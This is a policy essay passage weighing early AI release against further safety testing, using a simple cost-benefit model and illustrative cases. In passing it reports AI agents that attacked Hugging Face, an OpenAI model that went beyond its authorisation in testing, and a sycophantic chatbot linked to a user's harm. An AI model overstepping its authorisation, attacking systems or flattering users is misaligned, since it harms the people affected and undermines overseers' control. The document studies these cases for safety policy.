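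Finally, one company's early release can push its rivals to shorten their own tests. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of AI companies wrote that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, called the race for customers and investors "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Both were discussing the pace of AI development in general. OpenAI's testers gave more direct evidence in 2025, when they told the Financial Times that competition had shortened their deadlines.

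Amodei thinks competition can also spread good practice. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He claims in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that other companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race to build stronger AI leads others to race too.

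OpenAI soon matched Anthropic's promise to embed outside evaluators, which supports Amodei's argument. But letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up weeks of sales, so this is weak evidence that if one company tested for longer, others would too.

### A simple model of the choice

The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. It refines the earlier rule for holding a release during a government review, by separating the chance of a flaw from the chance of finding it, and temporary harm from permanent harm:

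- *p* is the chance that the system has a serious flaw.
- *q* is the chance that the remaining tests would find that flaw.
- *h* is the harm the flaw does each week after release.
- *w* is the number of weeks until the developer fixes it.
- *I* is the harm that no fix can undo.
- *b* is the benefit of release each week.
- *d* is the number of weeks of testing left.

Waiting is better when:

*p* × *q* × (*h* × *w* + *I*) > *b* × *d*

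The left side is the average harm that waiting would prevent, and the right side is the benefit people lose by waiting. The model leaves out harm from flaws that the remaining tests would miss, because waiting doesn't prevent it. The product *h* × *w* resembles the cost of retrofitting weapons.

Suppose *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.5, *h* = 20, *w* = 2, *b* = 5 and *d* = 4, with harm and benefit in millions of dollars.

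| | No permanent harm (*I* = 0) | Large permanent harm (*I* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm that waiting prevents on average | 0.1 × 0.5 × 40 = 2 | 0.1 × 0.5 × 1,040 = 52 |
| Benefit lost by waiting | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Better choice | Release | Wait |

The two choices are equal when *I* is 360. If the developer can undo all the harm, waiting is no better than early release even when a flaw is certain (*p* = 1), because both sides would then equal 20.

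Waiting is also pointless if testers have nothing useful left to do, because *q* is then close to zero. Amodei thought proposals to pause AI in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He now thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

### What limited access changes

Giving a model to fewer people can strengthen the case for waiting, because it reduces the weekly harm and the weekly benefit but may not reduce the permanent harm. If the developer in the example releases the model to 1% of its customers, the weekly harm falls to 0.2 and the weekly benefit to 0.05, but the permanent harm, *I*, stays at 1,000. Waiting then prevents an average of about 50 in harm and gives up only 0.2 in benefit.

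Even in a limited release, permanent harm can remain large if one user is enough to cause it. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the partners in its expanded Glasswing programme, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. An agent available to only a few hundred organisations might therefore do enormous harm by damaging a single partner's code.

Limited access works better when the chosen users provide much of the benefit and the conditions of access reduce the worst harm. Suppose vetted defenders account for a fifth of the total benefit, so *b* = 1. They run the model on isolated machines and check its work, which cuts *h* to 0.2 and *I* to 20. Waiting would prevent about 1 in harm but lose 4 in benefit, so the developer should give them the model before testing ends.

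OpenAI also mentions the possibility of releasing tools or systems that an AI has developed instead of the AI itself. For example, a company could keep a hacking agent in-house and give software makers the patches it writes. Engineers can check each patch before they install it, and attackers don't get the agent.

### What the model leaves out

Developers don't know *p*. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is little or no historical data on rare and severe harms from AI, and that risk scores can seem more precise than they are. In the example with large permanent harm, waiting is better if *p* is above about 3.8%. A team that thought 1% and 10% equally likely should use the average, 5.5%, which favours waiting, but it would release if it assumed 1%.

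Better estimates may take a long time. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) thinks that research alone could take decades to produce a mature understanding of AI risks, and recommends that companies adopt rough safety rules early and keep revising them. The early release here is of safety rules, which a company can revise far more easily than a model people have already downloaded. A developer could start by writing down its estimates of *p* and *q* before each release and checking them against what happens.

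The model also adds up everyone's gains and losses, although they fall on different people. If the developer expected to bear only a fifth of the harm, it would count the 52 in the example as 10.4 and release the AI system, even though society would be better off waiting.

Liability can narrow this gap. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that AI companies remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they follow the safety rules, Mynavi News reported. Liability would work less well for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

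Competition widens the gap between the company's *b* and the public's. If a rival is about to launch a similar system, the company's *b* rises because it may lose many customers by waiting, while the public's *b* falls because people can soon use the rival's system instead. The model also leaves out the harm done if an early release leads rivals to cut their own tests short.

If a law required the same tests of every leading developer, companies would lose less business to competitors by waiting. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that voluntary promises aren't enough because a single company that abandons them can endanger the public. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race, and a rule that slowed everyone might help it stay ahead, which is a good reason to have someone independent design the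 tests.

### A change of tone

Suppose a developer wants to make its chatbot friendlier. Four weeks of tests remain, and the developer could return everyone to the old version in half a week. Let *b* = 2 and *I* = 10, with *p*, *q* and *h* as before. Waiting would prevent 1 in harm but lose 8 in benefit, so the developer should release the update.

A developer that releases early should still run the quickest and most useful tests first. If a two-day test for excessive agreement had a 40% chance of finding the flaw, it would prevent 0.8 in harm on average, while the delay would lose about 0.6 in benefit. OpenAI had no such test when it released the sycophantic version of GPT-4o.

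A chatbot's manner can sometimes contribute to permanent harm. Ziosi and colleagues cite the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations in which ChatGPT gave him harmful advice and mentioned suicide 1,275 times. The case doesn't show how much the chatbot's tone contributed to his death, but it shows that harm can build up over many chats, which short tests are likely to miss. With *I* at 1,000, the tone update should wait. Alternatively, if the developer could reliably identify people in distress, it could keep the old version for them and release the update for ordinary conversations.

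### An agent that can hack

An agent that can break into computers could do much greater permanent harm. In September 2026 Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly behaved as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, might take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He was expressing one executive's worry, not reporting a measurement.

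Suppose a flaw would cause $300 billion in damage, the remaining tests have a 50% chance of finding it, and a four-week delay would cost $400 million. Waiting is worthwhile if the chance that such a flaw exists is above about 0.27%, or one in 375. Nobody can estimate such a small chance reliably, so the developer should finish testing for unauthorised attacks before giving outsiders access.

An agent can choose the wrong target even when the customer has been vetted, so the developer also has to limit what the agent can reach, for example by blocking all websites except those on a short list. Once these limits are tested and in place, the developer could reasonably let defenders use the agent while other tests continue.

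GPT-6.1 Astra was a simpler case because OpenAI had already found in testing that the model went beyond its authorisation, so *p* was close to 1. OpenAI only had to decide whether to correct a known flaw before release, rather than whether to keep looking for one.

### A model that anyone can download

When a developer publishes a model's weights, *w* can be very large because people may keep using flawed copies for years. Suppose they use them for 100 weeks, there is no permanent harm, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example. Waiting would prevent an average of 100 in harm, while people would lose only 20 in benefits. The model's benefits would also last for years, but people would lose only four weeks of them in a four-week delay.

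OpenAI used similar reasoning when it delayed its open-weight model in 2025. OpenAI researcher Aidan Clark wrote, "This one can't be deprecated", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). Altman said OpenAI needed to review "high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take, according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*.

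The case for waiting is weaker if people can already download an equally capable model, because withholding another one would prevent little misuse. The developer would first have to check that its own model would be no more dangerous than the existing one if someone removed its safeguards and trained it further. Until those tests are done, researchers can use a hosted version, which the developer can still correct or switch off.
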